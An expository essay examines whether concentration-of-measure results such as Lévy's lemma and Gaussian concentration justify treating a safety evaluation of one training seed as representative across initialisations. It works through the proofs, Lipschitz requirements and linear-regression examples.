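# Does concentration of measure justify treating one random seed's safety evaluation as representative of a neural network's behaviour across initialisations?

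## What it means for one training run to be representative

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. A computer sets the weights to random values, then adjusts them step by step using training data. A developer who trained again from different random values would get a different network. Safety evaluations, which measure things like how often a chatbot helps with a dangerous request, usually test only one of these possible networks.

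Concentration of measure is a family of probability theorems about functions of many independent random inputs. Roughly, if such a function varies smoothly and does not depend heavily on any few inputs, it takes nearly the same value almost every time. A large network starts from millions or billions of random weights, and its result on a safety evaluation is a function of them. If that function meets the theorems' conditions, almost any initialisation would give nearly the same result, and one tested network would be representative of the others.

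### What a seed fixes

Training starts from the *initialisation*, the random weights a network has before it processes any data. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained the language model BERT 25 times, drawing the initial weights for each run from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, cut off at the tails. An optimisation algorithm then takes a small batch of training examples, computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the network's error on that batch, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Each MultiBERTs run repeated this step two million times, with 256 pieces of text in each batch. A saved copy of the trained weights is called a *checkpoint*.

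The random values come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a starting number, the *random seed*, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so fixing it can make a training run reproducible, as *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists what the seed typically controls: the starting point of optimisation, the order of the batches, and dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. Researchers can also give each source of randomness its own seed. In experiments on image networks, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) varied the initialisation, the data order and the random alterations of the training images one at a time. The *recipe* is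 everything about training except the seed: the architecture, the data, the objective and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights).

The seed does not control all the randomness in training. Graphics processors can carry out the same sum in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. According to *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), developers cannot control this effect with a seed. They can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15% with the software library used in the experiments. The effect can become large. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model twice more from its original seed, with initial weights identical to the last bit, and got networks that behaved differently.

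Language models complicate the word "seed" further because they are trained in stages. A long *pretraining* run on general text is followed by a shorter *post-training* stage, which starts from the pretrained weights and teaches behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. In the experiments of Chang and colleagues, the pretraining seed set both the initial weights and the data order, while the post-training seed set only the order of the training examples. A study that repeats only post-training therefore does not vary the initialisation, so it cannot show how models with other initialisations would have behaved.

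### From a checkpoint to a score

A typical safety evaluation gives a model a fixed list of prompts, has a person or another model grade each response, and averages the grades. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one set of weights, reports an evaluation that used harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model's responses did not facilitate the harm in 94.67% of cases. Subtracting this share from 1 gives a *safety score* of 0.0533, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is worse. With the instructions that accompany the model in Anthropic's consumer app, the same weights scored 0.0047, so the evaluation has to specify the model's setup as well as the prompts.

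Some notation makes the rest easier. Write θ₀ for the initialisation and ξ for all the other random choices: data order, dropout, the order of post-training examples, hardware effects. The *training map* A takes the two to the trained weights A(θ₀, ξ). The evaluation F takes trained weights to a score. The score of a run is then

F(A(θ₀, ξ)),

with the recipe fixed inside A and the prompts, grader and surroundings fixed inside F. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, write training in almost the same way, as a function of the training set and of the "optimization randomness".

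F here means the score a checkpoint would get if measurement had no noise. Real evaluations only estimate F, because they use a finite number of prompts and because language models' responses are partly random, which is why Chang and colleagues took 20 responses to every prompt. Using more prompts and responses shrinks this error but gives no information about what a second training run would have scored.

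### The definition

Let μ be the mean of F(A(θ₀, ξ)) over seeds. A run is *representative within ε at level δ* if at most a fraction δ of seeds score further than ε from that mean:

P( |F(A(θ₀, ξ)) − μ| > ε ) ≤ δ.

Suppose the mean score μ is 0.06, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05. Then at least 95% of seeds score between 0.04 and 0.08. An evaluator who measures 0.05 on one randomly chosen seed still doesn't know μ, but this method gives a score within 0.02 of μ at least 95% of the time. Two runs with independent seeds will differ by no more than 0.04 at least 90% of the time, because each has at most a 5% chance of being more than 0.02 from μ. If instead half of all seeds scored 0.02 and half scored 0.42, the mean would be 0.22 and every run would be 0.20 away from it.

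The "fraction of seeds" is an idealisation. A seed is an integer that fixes the generator's output, but the probability P is defined as if that output were truly random and the hardware effects were drawn afresh for each run.

The condition in this definition is a property of a recipe and an evaluation together, not of a single run. Even when the condition holds, a given run may be one of the unlucky 5%, and an evaluator could not tell from its score alone. The same recipe can also meet the condition for one evaluation and fail it for another. The evaluator also must not have chosen the seed by its results. Developers often train several seeds and keep the one that does best on a validation set, which *We need to talk about random seeds* classes as a safe practice. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the chosen run is no longer a random draw, and its score will tend to overstate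 the recipe's typical performance on anything that resembles the selection test.

### Claims about a checkpoint and claims about a recipe

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Sellam and colleagues distinguished the "artifact", the particular model that an experiment tested, from the "procedure" that produced it. Similarly, a safety claim can be about one checkpoint or about the recipe used to train it.

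Anthropic's figure of 94.67% supports a checkpoint claim, because Anthropic ran the evaluation on the model's final snapshot. If users get those same weights, the claim does not depend on how networks from other seeds would behave, since those networks do not exist and cannot harm anyone. The claim could still fail for other reasons, such as requests unlike the ones tested. It also covers only the checkpoint that was evaluated. In August 2026 OpenAI had two releases of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time, one from July and one from August, so a score for one would not support a checkpoint claim about the other.

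OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a recipe claim. The company tested the model on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. It reported high refusal rates and said it believes they reflect "the effectiveness of our robustness training". OpenAI measured these rates on one checkpoint, but its explanation is about the training method. If the method is responsible, another run using it should refuse at a similar rate, and testing one model cannot establish that by itself. This way of reading results is common. Chang and colleagues observe that jailbreak benchmarks test one checkpoint and treat the jailbreaks that succeed as a property of its pretraining data and safety training.

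Comparisons between methods are also recipe claims, even when they seem only to report two numbers. If recipe A scores x and recipe B scores y, concluding that B is worse assumes that running A twice would return x twice, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) made the same complaint about research on language processing, where one model trained with method A may beat one trained with method B and lose to the next. The assumption can fail for safety scores too. In the most extreme case reported by *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. A developer who plans to retrain next month, or a laboratory that copies a published safety method, relies on a recipe claim even if no one has stated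 it.

### Two terms from the theorem

Concentration of measure could support such claims without more training runs, which is attractive when a run costs millions of dollars. The classic example is Lévy's lemma, whose conditions involve two technical terms.

The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the distance moved in its input. A function with a finite L is called Lipschitz. For example, moving from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) covers a distance of 1 and raises f(x, y) = 3x + 4y from 0 to 5. No other step of that length changes f by more, so L = 5. The average of 10,000 numbers has L = 0.01, because a step of length 1 raises the average most when it raises every number by 0.01, which raises the average by 0.01.

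L depends on the units of distance, so it helps to rescale each initial weight to variance 1 and measure the distance between initialisations in these *standard units*. For the MultiBERTs networks, changing one initial weight by 0.02 is then a step of length 1.

A random vector is *isotropic* if its component has the same distribution in every direction. For example, let x and y be independent weights, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The component of (x, y) in the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6x + 0.8y, which also follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The same holds for every other direction, so (x, y) is isotropic. If x and y are instead independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, the vector is not isotropic. Its component along either axis is always 1 or −1, but its component along the diagonal is 0 half the time and 1.41 or −1.41 otherwise, even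 though the variance is 1 in both directions.

### The argument in four parts

The case for letting one seed stand for a recipe runs as follows.

1. The randomness in a seed is isotropic, or otherwise of a kind that concentrates.
2. The safety score F(A(θ₀, ξ)) is Lipschitz in that randomness, with a small enough constant.
3. By the theorem, nearly all seeds then score close to the mean.
4. The score captures what the safety claim is about.

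Part 3 is a mathematical result that must hold if parts 1 and 2 do. Parts 1, 2 and 4 are claims about networks and evaluations, so they need evidence. If part 1 or part 2 is false, scores might still agree between seeds for some other reason, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to expect them to.

Part 1 includes the words "or otherwise" because a seed sets more than a vector of weights. Long sequences of independent coin flips have their own concentration theorems, even though they are not isotropic. A shuffled data order is not a vector with directions, and it also needs its own theorem.

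In part 2, the constant L covers training and evaluation combined. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.001 for each unit of distance between two sets of trained weights, and training stretches the distance between two initialisations at most fivefold. L is then at most 0.005. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the Gaussian form of Lévy's lemma requires L to be about 0.007 or less in standard units, so this hypothetical recipe would meet that requirement. If training could stretch distances a hundredfold, we could guarantee only that L is at most 0.1, and the theorem would give no useful bound even though the evaluation is just as smooth.

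Neal and colleagues published an argument that covers the first three parts. They used Lévy's lemma to bound how much a network's prediction for one input varies with its initialisation, under assumptions they call strong. Their bound concerns a prediction, so they did not need to address part 4.

A safety claim depends on individual behaviours as well as averages, because an attacker needs only one harmful request that works. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed and that did equally well on ordinary test data. The same networks performed differently from one another on stress tests, which probe specific behaviours that ordinary test data don't cover. An average over thousands of harmful requests could likewise stay steady from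 seed to seed while the particular requests that get through change.

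## Lévy's lemma and its Gaussian form

Lévy's lemma concerns the unit sphere in n dimensions, which consists of all vectors (x₁, …, xₙ) of length 1. Let f be a function on this sphere with Lipschitz constant L, let Ef be its mean over the sphere, and pick a point x uniformly at random. If n is greater than 2, then for every t > 0

P( |f(x) − Ef| ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−nt²/2L²).

If n = 1,000,000, L = 1 and t = 0.003, the right-hand side is exp(−4.5), so f differs from its mean by 0.003 or more on at most about 1.1% of the sphere. The Lipschitz condition alone would allow f to differ by as much as 3.14 between opposite points, which are a distance π apart along the surface.

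Distance here means distance along the surface. The lemma also holds for functions that are L-Lipschitz in straight-line distance, because the distance along the surface is never less than the straight-line distance.

Textbooks and papers state the lemma with many different constants. The version above comes from *Optimal constants in concentration inequalities on the sphere* (Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek, 2024). *Quantum Information Scrambling, Chaos, Sensitivity, and Emergent State Designs* (2024) quotes a much looser version, with 2 exp(−nt²/9π³L²) on the right-hand side. Since 9π³ is about 279, its exponent is about 140 times smaller. Such factors matter to an evaluator who wants to know whether a particular L is small enough, though pure mathematicians can often ignore them.

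### Where the lemma comes from

The lemma is named after Paul Lévy because it follows from an inequality that he and Erhard Schmidt proved independently in the late 1940s, according to *Isoperimetry and Gaussian Analysis* (Ledoux, 1994). The inequality is that round caps have the shortest boundary of all regions of a sphere with the same area. Mathematicians call such results *isoperimetric*.

Two decades later Vitali Milman turned this geometry into a general method. In 1971 he published a new proof of Dvoretzky's theorem, the result that every high-dimensional convex body has almost round slices. Milman chose the slices at random and used concentration on the sphere to show that most of them are almost round. Ledoux, in *The concentration of measure phenomenon*, dates the "real birth" of the subject to this proof. Pestov, in *MM-Spaces and Group Actions*, names three founding publications: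 Lévy's book, Milman's proof, and a later paper by Mikhail Gromov and Milman that set up a general framework. Milman acknowledged the debt to Lévy in the title of his 1988 survey, *The heritage of P. Lévy in geometrical functional analysis*. Ledoux's 1994 lectures, written to bring these ideas to probabilists, contain a short proof of the Gaussian version that does not use isoperimetry.

### The proof on the sphere

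The proof starts with sets and then moves to functions. Let A be a set that covers at least half of the sphere, and let its *enlargement* Aᵣ be the set of all points within distance r of A. The isoperimetric inequality implies that Aᵣ is at least as large as the enlargement of a hemisphere by the same distance.

*Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025) proves this by reflecting points across a hyperplane through the centre of the sphere. The proof moves each point of A on the more northerly side to its reflection, unless the reflection is already in A. The rearranged set is as large as A, and its enlargement is no larger than A's, because two points on the same side of the hyperplane are at least as close to each other as either is to the other's reflection.

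Among the sets that cover at least half of the sphere and have the smallest possible enlargement, we choose one that overlaps the southern hemisphere as much as possible (a compactness argument guarantees that one exists). If this set missed some patch of the southern hemisphere, it would have to include part of the north, since it covers at least half of the sphere. A suitably placed mirror would then move some of that northern part into the empty patch without increasing the enlargement, which contradicts our choice of the set with the most overlap. So the chosen set contains the whole southern hemisphere, and its enlargement is at least as large as the hemisphere's.

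It remains to calculate how much of the sphere an enlarged hemisphere leaves out. The points at angle θ north of the equator form a smaller sphere of radius cos θ, and their weight is proportional to cosⁿ⁻²θ. Write J(r) for the integral of cosⁿ⁻²θ from θ = r to π/2. The share of the sphere further than r north of the equator is then

T(r) = J(r) / 2J(0).

Compare this with cosⁿ⁻¹r, which equals n − 1 times the integral of cosⁿ⁻²θ sin θ over the same range. The ratio T(r)/cosⁿ⁻¹r is therefore a constant divided by a weighted average of sin θ between r and π/2. That average rises as r rises, so the ratio is largest at r = 0, where it equals ½. Hence T(r) ≤ ½ cosⁿ⁻¹r. Since cos r ≤ exp(−r²/2) for angles up to π/2,

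T(r) ≤ ½ exp(−(n − 1)r²/2).

With more work, Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek replaced n − 1 with n for every n above 2. The difference is negligible for a network with millions of weights, but n is simpler, so the rest of the proof uses it.

On the Earth's surface, a sphere in three dimensions, the southern hemisphere and a strip 0.003 radians (about 19 kilometres) wide just north of the equator together cover 50.15% of the area. On a sphere in a million dimensions, a hemisphere and a strip of the same angular width together cover at least 99.4%.

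Another proof in Klartag's lectures, which follows Gromov and Milman, gives worse constants but makes it easier to see why the leftover share shrinks exponentially. Let B be the set of points at least r away from A. The proof thickens A and B slightly into the interior of the ball. Because points of A and B are far apart, the midpoint between them lies well below the surface. All such midpoints therefore fit into a smaller ball of radius about 1 − cr², for some constant c, which has about (1 − cr²)ⁿ of the full ball's volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the volume of the set of midpoints is at least the geometric mean of the volumes of the two thickened sets. Since A is large, B must be exponentially small.

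Functions enter through the *median*. Let M be a median of f, so that f ≤ M on at least half of the sphere and f ≥ M on at least half. Take A to be the set where f ≤ M. Any point within distance t/L of A has f ≤ M + t, because f cannot rise by more than t over that distance. So f can exceed M + t only outside the enlargement of A by t/L, and

P( f > M + t ) ≤ ½ exp(−nt²/2L²).

The same argument applied to −f bounds the probability that f falls below M − t. Adding the two tails gives

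P( |f − M| > t ) ≤ exp(−nt²/2L²).

Concentration around the median implies concentration around the mean, with slightly worse constants, because the mean and median are close. The gap |Ef − M| is at most the average of |f − M|, which equals the integral of P(|f − M| > t) over all t > 0. By the last bound, this integral is at most L√(π/2n), or about 1.25L/√n. In a million dimensions with L = 1, the gap is therefore at most 0.00125. Aubrun and colleagues showed that the constants need not get worse, by finding the functions for which deviations from the mean are most likely and checking the bound for those.

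### The Gaussian version

A network's initial weights do not lie on a sphere of fixed radius. In the simplest case each weight is an independent draw from a bell curve, and after rescaling to standard units the initialisation is a standard Gaussian vector x with n components. If f is L-Lipschitz in ordinary distance, then

P( |f(x) − Ef| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2L²).

This form is the relevant one for seeds, with f(x) as the safety score of the run that starts from x and the other random choices ξ held fixed.

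One way to prove the Gaussian version is to start from spheres in even higher dimensions. Take N independent standard Gaussians, divide them by the length of the vector they form, and multiply by √N. The result is a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius √N. For large N the division and the multiplication nearly cancel, because the length is close to √N. The first n coordinates of the point are therefore almost exactly n independent Gaussians. Letting N grow carries the isoperimetric inequality over from the sphere to Gaussian vectors, and the caps turn into half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. Christer Borell, and independently Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson, proved this *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* in the 1970s. Let Φ(a) be the probability that one standard Gaussian is at most a. If a set A has probability Φ(a), then

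P( x is within distance r of A ) ≥ Φ(a + r).

If a set holds half of all initialisations, whether the safe half or the unsafe half, then a = 0 and the right-hand side is Φ(r), which is 0.9987 for r = 3. Nearly every initialisation is therefore within three standard units of that set. By comparison, two independent initialisations of a million weights are typically about 1,414 units apart.

The median argument now works exactly as on the sphere, but moving from the median to the mean loses more. Vershynin and Farrell (2006), in *Non-Asymptotic Theory of Random Matrices*, point out that the gap between the two shrinks like 1/√n on the sphere but has only a constant bound for Gaussian vectors. The integral used above bounds the gap by 1.25L at any n. With L = 0.0154, an evaluator who cares about deviations of 0.05 would have to allow for a gap of up to 0.019, so it is better to prove the bound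 around the mean directly.

Ledoux does so by partly redrawing the initialisation. Let y be a fresh standard Gaussian vector, independent of x, and mix the two:

e⁻ˢx + √(1 − e⁻²ˢ) y.

The squares of the two coefficients add to 1, so the mixture is again a standard Gaussian vector. Let fₛ(x) be the average over y of f evaluated at this mixture. At s = 0, fₛ is f. As s grows, the weight on x shrinks to 0 and fₛ approaches the constant Ef. Moving x by some distance moves the mixture by e⁻ˢ times that distance, so fₛ has Lipschitz constant at most e⁻ˢL.

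The proof tracks this flattening. The *gradient* ∇f is the vector of f's slopes in each coordinate direction, and its length |∇f| is the steepest slope at that point. For a smooth function φ, integration by parts gives

d/ds E φ(fₛ) = −E[ φ″(fₛ) |∇fₛ|² ].

Choose φ(u) = exp(λu) for a positive number λ, and write G(s) for E exp(λfₛ). Because |∇fₛ| is at most e⁻ˢL, the logarithm of G falls at a rate of at most λ²L²e⁻²ˢ. Adding up the fall from s = 0 to infinity gives

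E exp(λ(f − Ef)) ≤ exp(λ²L²/2).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that f − Ef is at least t is then at most exp(−λt + λ²L²/2). Choosing λ = t/L² minimises this bound and gives exp(−t²/2L²). The same bound holds for −f, and adding the two produces the factor 2. Aubrun and colleagues proved that the Gaussian bound, too, holds without this factor, though they note that the version with the 2 is cited most often.

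### A bound that needs only the average slope

L is a worst case. One steep place anywhere in the space of initialisations, however improbable, makes it large. The *Poincaré inequality* replaces the worst case with an average:

Var f ≤ E|∇f|².

The bound Var f ≤ E|∇f|² follows from the same calculation with φ(u) = u². The variance of f is the total fall in E fₛ² as s goes from 0 to infinity, which is the integral of 2E|∇fₛ|². The gradient of fₛ at x is e⁻ˢ times an average of gradients of f at mixtures, and the mixtures are standard Gaussian. So E|∇fₛ|² is at most e⁻²ˢE|∇f|², and the integral is at most E|∇f|². Klartag (2024) recounts in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* that Poincaré published an inequality of this kind in the 1890s. On the unit sphere the right-hand side has an extra factor of 1/(n − 1). Klartag calls functions with a bound on E|∇f|² "Lipschitz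 on average".

Suppose a score has slope 0.004 at 99.99% of initialisations and slope 0.2 at the remaining 0.01%. L is then at least 0.2, so for t = 0.05 the Gaussian bound is at least 1.94, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The average squared slope, however, is about 0.00002, so the standard deviation over seeds is at most 0.0045. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 0.8% of seeds score 0.05 or more from the mean.

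The result is weaker for extreme deviations. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the share of seeds more than t from the mean by Var f/t², which falls much more slowly than exp(−t²/2L²) as t grows. The variance bound also requires the function to have a gradient, so it does not cover a score that jumps from one value to another.

### Why n disappears

The sphere's bound tightens as n grows, while the Gaussian bound does not contain n. This difference comes from scale, since both bounds describe nearly the same geometry.

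A vector on the unit sphere has length 1, so its coordinates are typically about 1/√n in size. In a standard Gaussian vector, each coordinate instead has variance 1, so the vector's length is about √n. *Concentration of measure in probability and high-dimensional statistical learning* (Aubrun, 2020) derives precise limits on this length by applying Gaussian concentration to it as a function with L = 1. For a million weights, more than 99.99% of initialisations have a length between 997 and 1,003. A Gaussian vector therefore lies very close to a sphere of radius √n.

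To use Lévy's lemma there, shrink that sphere to radius 1. Every distance becomes √n times smaller while f takes the same values, so the Lipschitz constant becomes √n times larger. Putting L√n in place of L gives

exp(−nt²/2(L√n)²) = exp(−t²/2L²),

and n cancels.

An easy mistake is to measure L in standard units and then use the sphere's formula. Suppose n = 1,000,000 and L = 0.1 in standard units. For deviations of 0.05, the mistaken calculation gives a bound of exp(−125,000), which is practically zero. The correct Gaussian bound is 2 exp(−0.125), or 1.76, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

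High dimension by itself thus provides no protection. Three simple functions of n independent standard Gaussians make the point.

| Function | L | Variance | Standard deviation at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The average of all coordinates | 1/√n | 1/n | 0.001 |
| The sum of all coordinates | √n | n | 1,000 |

The average, the first coordinate and the sum all depend on the same random vector in a million dimensions. The average is almost constant because each coordinate has little influence and the coordinates' fluctuations mostly cancel. The variance of the first coordinate does not depend on the other 999,999, while the variance of the sum grows with every coordinate added. In each case the variance equals L², so n affects the spread only through L.

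The same reasoning works without rescaling the weights. If every raw weight has standard deviation σ, and the score changes by at most K per unit of distance in weight space, then L = Kσ. For the MultiBERTs networks, σ was about 0.02, so K = 5 gives L = 0.1. If a recipe made σ smaller as the network grew, the score would become more concentrated, provided that K grew more slowly than σ shrank.

### The requirement for a safety score

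Suppose an evaluator wants at most 1% of seeds to score more than 0.05 from the mean. The Gaussian bound guarantees this if 2 exp(−t²/2L²) is at most 0.01 at t = 0.05. Solving for L gives

L ≤ t / √(2 ln(2/δ)) = 0.05 / √(2 ln 200) ≈ 0.0154,

where δ = 0.01 is the share of seeds allowed outside the range. Moving the initialisation by one standard unit, in whatever direction and from whatever starting point, may then change the final score by at most 0.0154. In the MultiBERTs networks' raw weights, the same requirement is a K of about 0.77 or less.

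Dropping the unnecessary factor of 2, as Aubrun and colleagues allow, relaxes the limit only to 0.0165. The loose constant 9π³, converted to standard units, would tighten the limit to 0.0013, so an evaluator who used it could reject a recipe that easily qualifies.

The permitted L is much more sensitive to the deviation the evaluator allows than to the share of exceptions, δ. Halving the allowed deviation halves the permitted L, but reducing δ from 1% to one in a million lowers it only from 0.0154 to 0.0093, because L depends on δ through the square root of a logarithm.

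A function can meet the slope limit and still take very different values at different places. At a slope of 0.0154, a score can climb from 0 to 1 over 65 standard units, which is less than 5% of the typical distance between two initialisations of a million weights. The slope limit and that distance alone would therefore allow the two initialisations to have any scores from 0 to 1. The theorem is stronger because it shows that such a function is close to its mean at almost all initialisations.

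The Poincaré inequality gives a second sufficient condition for the same requirement. By Chebyshev's inequality, a variance of at most 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025 is enough, and the Poincaré inequality guarantees this if the root-mean-square slope is at most 0.005. This limit is about three times smaller than 0.0154, but it applies to a typical slope instead of the steepest one. Researchers can estimate the root-mean-square slope by sampling initialisations, whereas no finite sample can rule out a steeper slope elsewhere.

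### A sufficient condition

The guarantee holds only if L is at most 0.0154. If L is larger, we can't infer from it how much seeds differ.

The score 0.06 + 0.01 sin(1000x₁), where x₁ is one initial weight in standard units, has a slope that reaches 10, about 650 times the limit. Yet every seed scores between 0.05 and 0.07. The Poincaré inequality is also too loose to be useful here, because it bounds the variance by the average squared slope, which is about 50, while the true variance is 0.00005. A training process that is very sensitive to small changes in the initial weights could likewise produce consistent scores, if the evaluation averages away or ignores the resulting differences between networks.

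Even a sharper theorem could not certify much larger values of L if it used only L. One example is a score of 0.5 + Lx₁, cut off at 0 and 1. With L = 0.0154, about 0.11% of seeds score more than 0.05 from the mean, well below the guaranteed 1%. But the share passes 1% once L exceeds 0.0194. A theorem that uses only L must also hold for this score, so it cannot guarantee 1% when L is above 0.0194. Certifying a recipe with a larger L takes further information, such as its average slope or measured scores from several seeds.

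One such piece of information is that the function is steep only on a small part of its domain. *The Lanczos Algorithm Under Few Iterations* (2019) studies the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the eigenvalues of large matrices and, like training, begins from a random vector. The algorithm's output is not Lipschitz on the whole sphere of starting vectors, so the paper uses a local form of Lévy's lemma, which requires the Lipschitz condition only on a set Ω that covers most of the sphere. The output then concentrates around its median, but not necessarily around its mean, because very large values outside Ω can move the mean far from the median.

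A safety score stays between 0 and 1, which limits how far a small set of initialisations can move its mean. Suppose the score is L-Lipschitz on a set Ω of initialisations, and a share η of all initialisations lies outside Ω. The score on Ω can always be extended to a function on the whole space that is still L-Lipschitz and between 0 and 1. The mean of this function differs from the score's true mean by at most η. Therefore at most a share 2 exp(−t²/2L²) + η of seeds have scores that differ from the true mean by t + η or more. With L = 0.0154, η = 0.001 and t = 0.05, at most about 1.1% of seeds have scores more than 0.051 from the true mean.

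The condition on Ω applies to every pair of points in it, including pairs on opposite sides of a removed region. If the score is 0.02 on one side of a narrow cliff and 0.42 on the other, removing the cliff still leaves points close together on either side whose scores differ by 0.40. The condition still fails, because at L = 0.0154 those points would have to be at least 26 standard units apart.

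## Where predictions provably agree across seeds

Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much predictions vary between seeds. The model multiplies each number in an input x by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is θ·x, where θ is the vector of n weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights θ₀ and fits them to a set of training examples.

When a model has at least as many varied training examples as weights, only one set of weights fits best, and training reaches it from every seed. Seeds start to matter when the model is *over-parameterised*, meaning it has more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the one that gradient descent reaches depends on the initialisation.

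Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. The second weight has no effect on the error, so gradient descent moves the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at its initial value b. The trained model predicts 3 for (1, 0) whatever the seed, but its prediction for (1, 1) is 3 + b, which differs from seed to seed.

The same thing happens with any number of weights. Each update is a combination of the training inputs, so the part of θ at right angles to all of them never changes. Write P⊥x for the part of x at right angles to all the training inputs. The trained prediction is then P⊥x·θ₀ plus a number that depends only on the training data. If each initial weight is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/n, the variance over initialisations is

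Var(θ·x) = |P⊥x|²/n,

as Neal and colleagues showed. In standard units the prediction has Lipschitz constant L = |P⊥x|/√n, so its variance is exactly L².

Whether this variance vanishes in high dimension depends on the length of the input vectors. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and the test input points in a random direction.

| Number of weights | Standard deviation over seeds, input of length 1 | Standard deviation over seeds, input of length √n |
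|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 1.00 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |

If the designer rescales each input to length 1 as the number of features n grows, the seed hardly affects a large model's predictions. If every feature instead stays around 1 or −1, the input has length about √n, and adding weights makes predictions differ slightly more across seeds because the training examples fix a smaller share of the directions.

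### Neal and colleagues' theorem

Neal and colleagues extended this picture to neural networks. They divide the space of weights into a subspace M of relatively low dimension, where learning takes place, and M⊥, which consists of all the directions at right angles to M. Their theorem has four assumptions:

1. The component of the weights in M⊥ has no influence on the optimisation, which leaves it at its initial value.
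2. Training always ends with the same component in M, whatever the initialisation.
3. The trained network's prediction for a given input is Lipschitz in the M⊥ component.
4. The initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/n.

The proof is short. By the first two assumptions, the trained weights are a fixed vector plus the initial M⊥ component. The prediction is therefore a function of a Gaussian vector, and by the third assumption it is Lipschitz. Let K be its largest slope per unit of raw weight, as in the previous section. Each weight has standard deviation 1/√n, so the slope in standard units is K/√n, and the Gaussian form of Lévy's lemma gives

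P( |prediction − mean| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/2K²).

Adding up these probabilities over all t bounds the variance by a constant times K²/n. The Poincaré inequality gives the same bound with a constant of 1. Neal and colleagues write L for K and N for n, which makes the bound of order L²/N. It goes to zero if L = o(√N), meaning L grows more slowly than √N. For a million weights and K = 10, the standard deviation over seeds is at most 0.01. With K = 1,000 the bound is 1, which is too loose to be useful for a prediction between 0 and 1.

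The proof relies only partly on Lévy's lemma. The first two assumptions already imply that training copies one part of the initialisation and discards the rest, so it cannot amplify a difference between two seeds. Neal and colleagues cite some evidence for their assumptions. One earlier study found that the number of weight directions needed to learn a task did not depend on model size, and another found that gradient descent stays mostly within a small subspace for long periods.

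Even so, the second assumption is hard to reconcile with hidden units, the units in a network's inner layers. If we swap two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, the network computes the same function. If we swap them in the initialisation, training ends at the original result with those two units swapped. The second assumption requires both results to have the same component in M. If M contained the direction of one weight of the first unit, that weight would have to end up equal to its counterpart in the second. M therefore cannot contain any direction that distinguishes the two units, but trained networks normally depend on different units responding to different things.

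### Initial weights of realistic size

The fourth assumption also differs from ordinary practice. In their own experiments, Neal and colleagues made the initial variance inversely proportional to the network's *width* (the number of units in a layer), not to its total number of weights. The usual reason, given in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs* (2025), is that larger initial weights would make signals inside the network grow without limit as the width increases.

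Smaller weights cause the opposite problem. In a network of width 1,000, each unit adds up 1,000 signals from the layer below. If the signals are about 1 in size and the weights have variance 1/1,000, the sum is also about 1. But a single weight matrix between two such layers has a million entries, so a variance of 1/n would be at most one in a million. The sum would then be at most about 0.03, and after ten layers the signal would have shrunk by a factor of at least about 10¹⁵.

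With an initial variance of 1/w, where w is the width, the bound on the variance of a prediction becomes K²/w instead of K²/n. We can estimate K from the last layer alone. The network's output is a₁φ₁ + … + a_wφ_w, where φᵢ is the activation (output signal) of unit i in the last hidden layer and aᵢ is its output weight. Changing aᵢ alters the output at a rate of φᵢ, so if the activations are about 1 in size, the gradient in the output weights has length about √w. Unless most of this gradient lies in M, K is therefore at least about √w, and K²/w is at least about 1 at any width. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) similarly notes that, when the network is written this way, the gradient's size grows without bound as the width increases.

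We can calculate the variance directly here, which is necessary because a large upper bound doesn't prove that the variance is large. Before training, the output is a sum of w random terms, each with variance about 1/w, so its variance is about 1 at any width. The sum is also nearly Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. The output's L is about 1, which places it between the average and the sum in the previous section's table.

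As an untrained network gets wider, its outputs approach a *Gaussian process*, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, under this scaling, the variance of a random network's output stays at the same order as the width changes, while each unit's contribution becomes small.

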